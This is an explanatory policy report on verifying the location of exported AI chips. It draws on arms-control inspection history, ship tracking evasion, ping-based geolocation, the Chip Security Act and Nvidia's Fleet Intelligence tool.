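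The standard safeguards agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It also lets the agency make some routine inspections unannounced. The Additional Protocol requires 24 hours' notice for most of the wider access it grants, but only two hours if inspectors are already at the site and want to see another building there. Cameras and seals can record what moves during the notice period.

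Under the INF Treaty, a country had to announce a short-notice inspection at least 16 hours before its team landed, but it could name the site later. Once the site was named, the host had one hour to stop treaty missiles and launchers from leaving it and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a team had at most ten inspectors and could stay for no more than 24 hours. Each side used its full quota of 60 such inspections in the first three years. New START later increased the notice to 32 hours before a team arrived in the country.

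The one-hour limit mattered most because that hour was the only time when the host knew which site would be inspected and could still legally clear it. Removing a missile during the rest of the journey would itself have broken the treaty, and satellites might have seen it.

Short notice would work fairly well against an owner who had to fill a whole hall with servers before inspectors arrived. An eight-chip server can weigh 130 kilograms, so 500 of them would weigh 65 tonnes, and technicians would need time to install them. Short notice would work less well against someone hiding a few undeclared chips, which could be carried out in a bag too small for satellites to detect. A freeze at a data centre would also have to cover deliveries, because a chip inspector may be checking that declared servers are present. The INF freeze covered only departures because inspectors were looking for missiles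 that should not have been there.

Data centres have staff on duty day and night, so admitting inspectors within a few hours should be practical. For export officers, the host government is the greater obstacle. Avellar allows for unannounced inspections, but under the proposed procedure the company first uploads an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. Requesting these documents would warn the company. The company could instead keep them up to date, much as some approved foreign data centres must already maintain inventory logs and report twice a year.

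### "Periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has backed adding a group of chip measures. The text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as a mechanism. It also accepts periodic statements by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, electronic location checks, and any other method or combination that the commerce secretary finds convincing.

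Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or short-notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, was discussing the version a House committee passed in March 2026, but the later amendment keeps the same wording.

The criticism is correct about the amendment's text, which does not specify who chooses the sample, how many chips auditors must test or how much warning the owner gets. An "inventory" could even be the owner's own count. The bill's sponsors do not appear to have answered Rehman, but the amendment partly addresses the criticism. It would let the secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", which could include unannounced visits with random samples. The secretary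 could also set stricter requirements for riskier regions, but the amendment does not require any of these measures.

The drawback of random dates is that a long time can pass without an audit. If audits come at random and average one a year, the chance of at least one is only about 8 per cent in a given month, 63 per cent over a year and 86 per cent over two. An audit on a fixed date is certain to happen, and it can catch a smuggler who has sold the servers and cannot borrow replacements. It is probably best to combine scheduled and surprise inspections, as Rehman notes that nuclear safeguards do.

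Two other clauses could limit the value of any audit. Auditors need a list of the chips to draw a random sample, but the amendment does not require the secretary to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, saying only that the secretary "may" do so. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. The March text also required a rule that someone inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations. Under the June amendment, the rule "may include" such a requirement. If the department left it out, an auditor could find a dummy server and have no duty under the rule to tell BIS.

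## Can a reported location be trusted?

Between inspections, a regulator who wants to know where AI chips are must rely on someone's report. Large ships have reported their positions automatically for about two decades, and sanctions investigators have learned a good deal about how crews falsify those reports. International rules require most of these ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio unit that broadcasts the ship's name, identification numbers, position and speed every few seconds while the ship is moving. AIS is meant to prevent collisions, so its designers could assume that crews wanted others to know where they were. The messages have no cryptographic signature, and the crew controls the unit.

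### How ships hide

A crew can stop broadcasting its ship's location. The crew of the *Wise Honest*, one of North Korea's largest cargo ships, did so in August 2017. American prosecutors, who later applied to seize the ship, said a photograph showed it at the North Korean port of Nampo in March 2018, where it loaded coal. Indonesia detained it less than three weeks later, more than seven months after it stopped broadcasting.

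A missing AIS signal is weak evidence of guilt because missing signals are so common. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels and more than a fifth of transport and energy ships did not appear in public tracking data. Some had no duty to broadcast, and others were in areas with poor reception. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it shows little more than a ship's size and position, so investigators usually need a photograph to identify the ship.

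A ship that broadcasts a false position looks less suspicious than one that stops broadcasting. *Fake Signals and American Insurance* (2023), a New York Times investigation, reported that the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* had broadcast a position west of Japan while satellite images showed it at the Russian oil port of Kozmino. It was one of six tankers in the investigation with the same American insurer. Western insurers may cover Russian oil only if the seller keeps to a price cap, so a crew with such insurance has a reason to hide a visit to Russia.

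American forces seized another tanker, the *Skipper*, off Venezuela in December 2025. Its broadcasts had placed it at an Iraqi oil terminal that July, but the terminal had no record of it. Kpler, a company that tracks cargoes, told BBC Verify that the ship had loaded at Kharg Island in Iran instead. A satellite image from November also showed it at a Venezuelan port that its broadcasts had not revealed. The crew did not control the terminal's records or the satellite image. But the public did not learn of the Iranian visit until five months later, when the oil was presumably long gone.

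Someone other than the crew can also falsify a ship's position, so a ship that appears to be on dry land may have a crew that is not trying to deceive anyone. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference with satellite navigation affected nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf, according to the maritime analysis company Windward.

The hardest cases involve a false identity. In October 2018 the tanker *Yuk Tung*, which was already under UN sanctions, posed as another ship, the *Maika*, to receive fuel at sea for North Korea. The real *Maika* was off West Africa, so anyone who had searched worldwide for its identification number could have noticed that the ship seemed to be in two places. An inspector might catch borrowed chips the same way, by finding the same fingerprint at two sites. The case was described in a March 2019 report by the UN panel of experts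 that monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

Later smugglers avoided the risk of a duplicate identity. Every large ship has a number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which should stay with the hull until the ship is scrapped. *Unmasked* (2021), a report by the Washington research group C4ADS, identified 11 ships in schemes that obtained new numbers by deceiving the IMO. A ship with a bad record could then sail under a clean identity that no other ship was using. C4ADS called this vessel identity laundering. Comparing broadcasts with the register would not have exposed it, because the number was genuine and only the information used to obtain it was false. Investigators had to compare the ships' histories and their appearance in photographs.

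Cruder methods also still work. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Finnish research group, counted 113 ships that carried Russian oil under a false flag in the first nine months of 2025. A ship sails under a false flag when it claims to be registered in a country that has not registered it. A port officer could expose the false claim by contacting that country, but a ship at sea can go a long time without anyone checking.

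### Outside evidence for chips

No satellite can see an AI chip inside a building, but some of the other evidence has an equivalent for chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap resembles the *Skipper*'s missing visit to Iraq because it comes from comparing two records that the smuggler does not control. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss. Trade data cannot show which servers moved or who bought them, and they become available only after the goods have arrived.

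American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The trackers can help build criminal cases, and they work in transit, when chips have no power and cannot send their own signal. However, a tracker shows only where the packaging is, and a smuggler who repacks the goods may leave it behind. Investigators can use trackers on selected shipments, but a regulator would need something else for hundreds of thousands of chips already in use.

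### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification measures a chip's location from outside instead of accepting the chip's own report. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which sends back a reply signed with its secret key. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

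No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* between server and chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt*/2

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that contacted it. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the signal went by fibre the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

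An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could make the trip, so a chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. An export officer can use this limit to rule out distant locations. If a buyer says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, they should be about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. China's island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even at the full speed of light. A valid reply in six milliseconds would show that the chip was within 900 kilometres of the server and so could not be in Hainan, but it would not show that the chip was in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia.

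Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. Delaying the replies makes the circles larger. This may leave the regulator with no useful answer, but it cannot exclude the chip's true position. The method is less useful when the forbidden place is nearby. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China. A chip that took a millisecond to sign would fail this test even if it were beside the server.

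Internet congestion can also make a chip at its reported location look too far away. Inspectors can correct for this by repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply. If congestion delayed four out of five replies at random, the chance that all 20 replies would be late is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Repetition does not help a chip in China pass the test, because none of its replies can arrive sooner than the physical limit allows.

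This protection depends on the speed the regulator assumes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that an owner with a private fibre line can avoid the usual detours and congestion. If ordinary traffic between two cities covers only 100,000 kilometres per second, a regulator using that figure would calculate a distance of 500 kilometres from a 10-millisecond reply, although a chip with a good private line could be 1,000 kilometres away. Some newer links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. It is safest to assume that every owner has one, but this makes the circles bigger and requires more servers. IAPS estimates that timing methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on conditions.

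### Which chip replied?

A fast reply proves that something near the server can sign with a particular key. If the key exists only inside one chip, that chip must be near the server. But if someone has copied the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply with the correct timing in place of a chip in China, much as the *Yuk Tung* used another ship's name. Ping-based verification is therefore only as secure as the keys or fingerprints that identify the chips.

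Relaying the message to the real chip would not work, because the extra ten milliseconds would stand out in a ping, though an inspector could miss them in a two-second test calculation. Tech Policy Press' objection that owners could route pings through proxy networks fails for the same reason, since an intermediary cannot shorten the trip to a chip in China. The objection would be sound for a system that inferred location from a network address. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a security layer in the chip that signs the ping and returns it as quickly as possible, so an owner can neither forge the reply nor relay it without a noticeable delay.

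The register of chips also has to be accurate. The 11 ships C4ADS identified had genuine IMO numbers issued on the basis of false information. If a reseller could register a chip to a buyer who never received it, the signed replies would be just as misleading. A chip should enter the register at the factory, before any buyer can misdescribe it. IAPS thinks a central register combined with timed pings would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state opponents.

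### What about chips that do not reply?

Tech Policy Press makes a stronger point when it notes that owners can disable pings. The new owner of a smuggled chip can keep it off the internet instead of faking its response, and many AI calculations need no outside connection. Avellar adds that the method reveals little during shipping and storage. A customer with servers in boxes, as in the Supermicro case, could say that nobody had switched them on yet.

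As with ships, most silent chips may have legitimate reasons for their silence. Suppose a regulator monitors a million exported chips and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them, all now silent. If 1 per cent of the others are offline for repairs, storage or network faults, another 9,950 chips are silent too. Only about a third of the silent chips would be smuggled, and sending an officer to look for each one would waste a lot of time.

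The pattern of silent chips would be more informative than the individual cases. Repairs usually affect a few machines at once, so 500 servers from one buyer that fell silent in the same week would deserve a visit. IAPS expects regulators to follow groups of chips, such as those with the same buyer or shipping company. It also suggests looking for chips whose usual reply time suddenly changes, which may mean that someone has moved them, although a new network route could have the same effect. A licence could set a date by which new chips must start replying and require the owner to show an inspector any that stay silent. Without such a rule, a smuggler would face no penalty for letting chips go silent.

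### Why pings and inspections came out ahead

In September 2026, Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by whether it is accurate, secure against cheating, and repeatable by officials, and whether outsiders can verify its result.

The study covers five families of methods:

| Method | How it would locate a chip | Passed all four criteria? |
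| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software or records list what the owner holds | No |
| Geolocation | Satellite navigation, nearby networks or timed pings | Pings only |

In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says that all the rejected methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. A chip's arrival by post does not show where it was before. An owner can stage a video or, as Avellar warns, use AI to generate one. With satellite navigation, the device works out its own position and then reports it, which is the weakness that tanker crews exploit. IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can feed a receiver a false position, and that satellite signals may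 not reach the inside of a data centre. Methods based on phone masts or wireless networks can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, far better than timing, but they rely on infrastructure that someone can imitate. A regulator should prefer a method that is hard to fake, even if it gives a less precise location.

CSET then compared the two methods that had passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The gap should widen as exports grow, because one server can ping many chips while every inspection needs a person on site.

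The ten million simulations can show that the result holds under many different assumptions about prices and smuggling rates, but no smuggler has yet had to adapt to such a system. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. CSET also insists that the method has "significant shortcomings" that reduce its net value and have had too little attention. It therefore concludes only that pings would make smuggling more expensive and produce leads, which inspectors would still have to investigate. Navies and coastguards use AIS in the same way, since an odd track is a reason to look at a ship but is seldom enough to convict its owner.

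The cost is uncertain as well. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later cited an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. Using existing cloud servers might cost less, and a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used some of Google's cloud servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Spread over a million chips, even the highest estimate is about $12.50 per chip per year, which is very little compared with the price of a chip. That figure excludes the cost of officials to follow up the results.

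The study also recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, keep track of where each chip should be and report any that is elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise, a reseller's closure could leave no one responsible for its chips. CSET proposes that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The Supermicro case supports this advice, since a company with sales to protect supervised much of the checking.

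### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025.

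The requirement would apply to a cloud provider like Singapore's Megaspeed, but not to a manufacturer or university that buys servers for its own use. A smuggler could respond by presenting the buyer as a different kind of business. Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence started as a service for customers rather than a way to police them. It displays a company's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software is free and open source. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could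 prevent smuggling.

A location-reporting tool's value to an inspector depends on how it determines the country. If it uses the network address or the customer's own entry, a dishonest customer could probably falsify the location, and the tool would be another inventory tool of the type that CSET rejected. If independent servers time the chip's signed replies, falsifying the location would be much harder. Cryptographic integrity checks do not establish location, since a chip can prove that its software is genuine from anywhere.

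Customers may accept Fleet Intelligence if it helps them get licences. Martin reports that under the new remote access rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would certainly install the tool if that led to approvals, but he worried that the rules were "vilifying an entire region". A location check that officials trusted could reduce that problem by letting an honest Malaysian buyer show where its chips are, so that it isn't penalised for what others in the region do.

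### Will the Chip Security Act require pings?

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory, but not necessarily pings. The text a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the commerce secretary choose among several mechanisms, including the audits and company statements already described. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable with techniques available when the law takes effect. Rehman points out that the secretary would have up to a year to impose the mechanism. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days.

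The bill has gone further than many observers expected. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three chip export measures to the annual defence bill and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair. Scott gave it on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But they were not law when Scott endorsed them, and even if they pass, the secretary could still choose a weak mechanism.

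The chip industry has questioned whether the technology works. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in July 2025 in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the remark. This is the recollection of one politician who wants the bill to pass, but it is plausible. Researchers have demonstrated timed replies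 on the H100, and James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show its processors already contain the key the method needs.

The basic function therefore looks untested rather than infeasible, at least on recent chips. Nobody has run such a system on a large scale against owners who were trying to defeat it, and a demonstration with a cooperative owner is weak evidence that it would withstand them. IAPS thinks a system could be ready in as little as six months, while critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Both could be right, because a software update may be enough to answer pings, but better protection for the keys may require new hardware. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one, which would provide some of the missing evidence. This would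 work best if BIS also paid independent teams to try to fool each method, as Los Alamos did with seals.

### Location checks and backdoors

China objects to the idea itself. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely. When American lawmakers moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces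 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Timing a signed reply gives only a rough location, does not reveal the data on the chip, and requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an AI safety lobbying group's reply to the bill's critics, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a chip to certain places). This wording would not stop a company from adding such a mechanism voluntarily.

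Chinese officials also have some reason to think that location checks could lead to controls. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if nobody could verify its location. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before each chip could connect. An export officer may welcome these powers, but a foreign customer may reasonably prefer a slower chip that no other government can switch off. Transformer reports a worry that tracking could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still well behind.

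An export law can impose location checks on unwilling buyers, though some may stop buying. A treaty would need China's agreement, and China would probably want to examine whatever answered the pings. The INF negotiators faced a similar problem with neutron detectors and let the host take one apart. A small program that signs a message would be much easier to examine than an entire GPU, particularly if it ran on a separate device with no access to the chip's calculations. But that device would need a secure connection to the chip, or the owner could leave the device in the declared data centre and move the chip elsewhere.

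## How were hidden stocks and undeclared sites found?

Inspections and pings both start from a list of chips. If a state leaves a data centre off the list, inspectors have no address to visit and no chip to ping, so they need another way to learn that it exists. Arms inspectors have faced the same problem, and four cases, two from Iraq and one each from North Korea and Iran, show what gave the hidden activity away and how long it took to find.

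### Iraq's enrichment plants

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was meanwhile building secret plants to enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235 until it was suitable for a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and put its value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion.

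The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare everything and gave inspectors much wider access. But Iraq's April 1991 declaration left out all its enrichment plants, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from IAEA reports.

The first team arrived in May. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and someone had since stripped the buildings and scattered debris from elsewhere over the traces. The inspectors again found empty buildings at a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory. But they noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit a transformer factory.

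American officials had their own clues. One official said the earliest may have been particles on Western hostages whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites and released in December 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in June 1991 a defecting Iraqi scientist described seeing calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. At least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the programme fled after the war, according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. American analysts had ruled out calutrons because the United States had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and they assumed Iraq would care about efficiency as much as they did.

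Soon after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets. The second team traced the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the magnets were gone. The team learned that they had been moved to another camp and arrived there unannounced. While the team was again arguing at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

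On 7 July 1991, Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It still denied working on a bomb, but inspectors disproved that with documents they seized in Baghdad in September, after a standoff of several days in a car park. Iraq held back much about its centrifuges, another enrichment method, until General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995.

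### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea made a false declaration about a plant that inspectors were allowed to enter. In May 1992 the government told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation at Yongbyon. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the cloths to laboratories. The results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

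The laboratories could date the plutonium because one form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium and so restarts the clock. If a sample contains *r* atoms of americium-241 for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the years since separation are

*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *r*)

Ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16, for example, correspond to ages of about one, two and three years. A single operation would have left plutonium of one age. Scrubbing a room removes most of the specks but does not change the ratio in those that remain.

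The plutonium in the plant's waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented, so there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere. American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had partly buried and planted over. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

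The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false but could not say by how much. They could tell from a speck of plutonium when an operation took place, but not how many kilograms it produced. Outside estimates of the hidden stock ranged from almost nothing to enough for one or two bombs.

### A renovated workshop in Tehran

The third case began with press reports in August 2002 of a large underground nuclear site at Natanz, Iran. When the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, Iran declared two enrichment plants there. The agency also asked about open-source reports of enrichment work at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran replied that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts but that nobody had tested them with nuclear material, there or anywhere else.

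The IAEA's first account of the dispute, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), describes how slowly Iran gave inspectors access. A workshop that only makes centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility, so Iran had no duty to declare it. Iran argued that visits and sampling would be obligatory only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet accepted. Inspectors saw some of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but could not take samples until August. The IAEA's August 2003 report notes that by then there had been "considerable modification of the premises", which might make the samples less accurate. Walls had been removed and much of the complex had new paint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran said it was turning a storeroom into a laboratory.

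The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. Laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so the renovators would have had to remove nearly every particle.

Two other pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion. Centrifuge experts judged that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz without testing machines on uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Some of this gas was also missing. A supplier country, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as China, had confirmed after repeated enquiries that it sold Iran uranium in 1991. When inspectors examined the gas cylinders, they found that one was lighter than declared. Iran blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms.

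According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran admitted in October 2003 that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye. The enriched particles were harder to interpret. Iran said the highly enriched ones had arrived on second-hand foreign components, and by 2005 the agency's results tended to support this for most of them. In early 2006 the agency was still tracing the source of the rest (IAEA 2006). The particles were good evidence that Iran's story was incomplete, but it would probably have been wrong to conclude from them that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium.

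### Iraq's missing missiles

Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and the ceasefire required it to give up those that remained. It declared about 50, and 48 of these were destroyed under the supervision of UNSCOM, the UN commission for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors suspected there were more. In March 1992 Iraq admitted it had hidden others and said it had secretly blown them up the previous summer.

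UNSCOM knew the starting number from the supplier, so it could subtract every use Iraq claimed: eight missiles in early training, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests, 93 in the Gulf War and 48 under supervision.

819 − 8 − 516 − 69 − 93 − 48 = 85

To check the last figure, inspectors dug up the wreckage, looked for serial numbers on the engines and compared them with delivery records and Iraqi documents. They identified the remains of 83 missiles, which left two unexplained. The missiles fired in wars were harder to check because inspectors had to rely on Iraqi records and whatever foreign governments had observed.

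Iraq destroyed the missiles without witnesses, which made an honest claim very hard to prove. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no evidence that it had kept any Scuds beyond 1991. The two missing missiles probably reflected a gap in the records.

### How long it took

| Case | First clue | Confirming evidence | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, enrichment | Particles on hostages; the power supply at Tarmiya | Defectors, overhead photographs, the convoy | About ten years in secret, then under two months from the first inspection to the admission |
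| North Korea, plutonium | Swipes from the declared plant | Mismatched waste, satellite images | One to three years before the samples; never resolved |
| Iran, Kalaye | Open-source reports | Particles, supplier's records, an underweight cylinder | Eight months from the question to the admission; 12 years after the uranium arrived |
| Iraq, missiles | Too few missiles declared | Soviet records, serial numbers on wreckage | About 11 months from the first declaration to the admission; more than six years to account for 817 |

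Inspectors usually had an answer within months once they knew where to look and could go there. Most of the delay came earlier, when they visited only what states had declared. For example, the twice-yearly visits to the declared parts of Tuwaitha could not have revealed Iraq's secret plants elsewhere.

Chips leave no isotopic trace. If an owner removes the servers from a hall and repaints it, no laboratory can tell from a swipe of the wall which chips were there or what they computed. This is a serious loss, because particle evidence was decisive at Yongbyon and helped at Kalaye, where the inspected party controlled the building and had months to prepare. Evidence held by people and suppliers outside the building carries over to compute verification much better, as does evidence from a building's power supply, which inspectors noticed at Tarmiya after the machines had gone.

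### Showing that a site is empty

A tip about a hidden site may also be wrong, and inspectors then have to satisfy themselves that nothing is there. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a rehearsal of this task that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held at a former Swiss air-defence base on 8 March 2023. Under an imaginary treaty, states had removed nuclear weapons from storage sites near their missiles and aircraft. Six inspectors had to confirm that the base, which measured about 600 by 400 metres and had 32 bunkers, no longer held any.

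The hosts provided a diagram that separated possible weapon stores from "auxiliary" buildings. The inspectors already knew from satellite images that some structures were missing from it, and they found more on foot. One was a bunker that looked identical to the declared stores. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors could only measure and photograph the door.

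They were more successful with simple methods in the bunkers they could enter. They looked inside boxes, tapped on a container to hear whether it was hollow, and lifted one end of another and found it far too light to contain a warhead.

The trouble came from a neutron counter. To allow for natural radiation, the inspectors first measured the background outside the bunker, which gave *B* = 13 counts in 150 seconds. They had agreed to treat an item as suspicious if it produced more than

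*B* + 4√*B* = 13 + 4√13 ≈ 28 counts

The container gave 45 counts. It was empty, but neutrons were leaking in from a radioactive source that the organisers had placed in the next bunker for a different test. The inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, although the site had none. Taking a background reading beside the container, or being allowed to move it, would have prevented the mistake. A higher threshold would still have detected the source, which gave 4,485 counts, but might have missed a shielded weapon.

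The organisers also tried to watch the base by satellite during the 44 hours between the notice of inspection and the inspectors' arrival. They approached six commercial companies, two of which could provide images in time. Cloud hid the site from optical cameras, but radar seemed to show one vehicle on an exit ramp during a ten-second exposure. A host could have moved a lot during the hours without satellite coverage, but would not have known when satellites were taking images.

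Podvig concludes that inspectors should be able to enter every building inside the perimeter instead of relying on the host's labels. The exercise shows how easily an honest host can look guilty, but not how often such an inspection would succeed, because the participants followed a script and nobody was hiding a weapon. Podvig also observes that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly and the most reliable sign of one has been a refusal to cooperate. The guards at the Iraqi camps, North Korea's closed waste stores and the long wait at Kalaye all fit this pattern.

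It should be easier to confirm that a data hall is empty than that a bunker is, because a few thousand servers cannot fit in a covered box. Inspectors would need to see every room and trace the main power cables to their ends, and even that would clear only one building on one day. The FAS collection records that the IAEA made the same point about the whole of Iraq in 1998, when it warned that finding "no indication" of banned items was different from establishing their "non-existence".

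### A ledger for chips

The subtraction that UNSCOM did with missiles is a simple case of material accounting, which nuclear inspectors use to decide whether anything is missing before they know where to search. For any period,

unexplained = opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses − counted stock

If the records and the count are both right, the difference between them is zero. Uranium inspectors never get exactly zero, because they have to weigh powders and estimate how much material has stuck to the pipes. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so in principle the records could match the count exactly.

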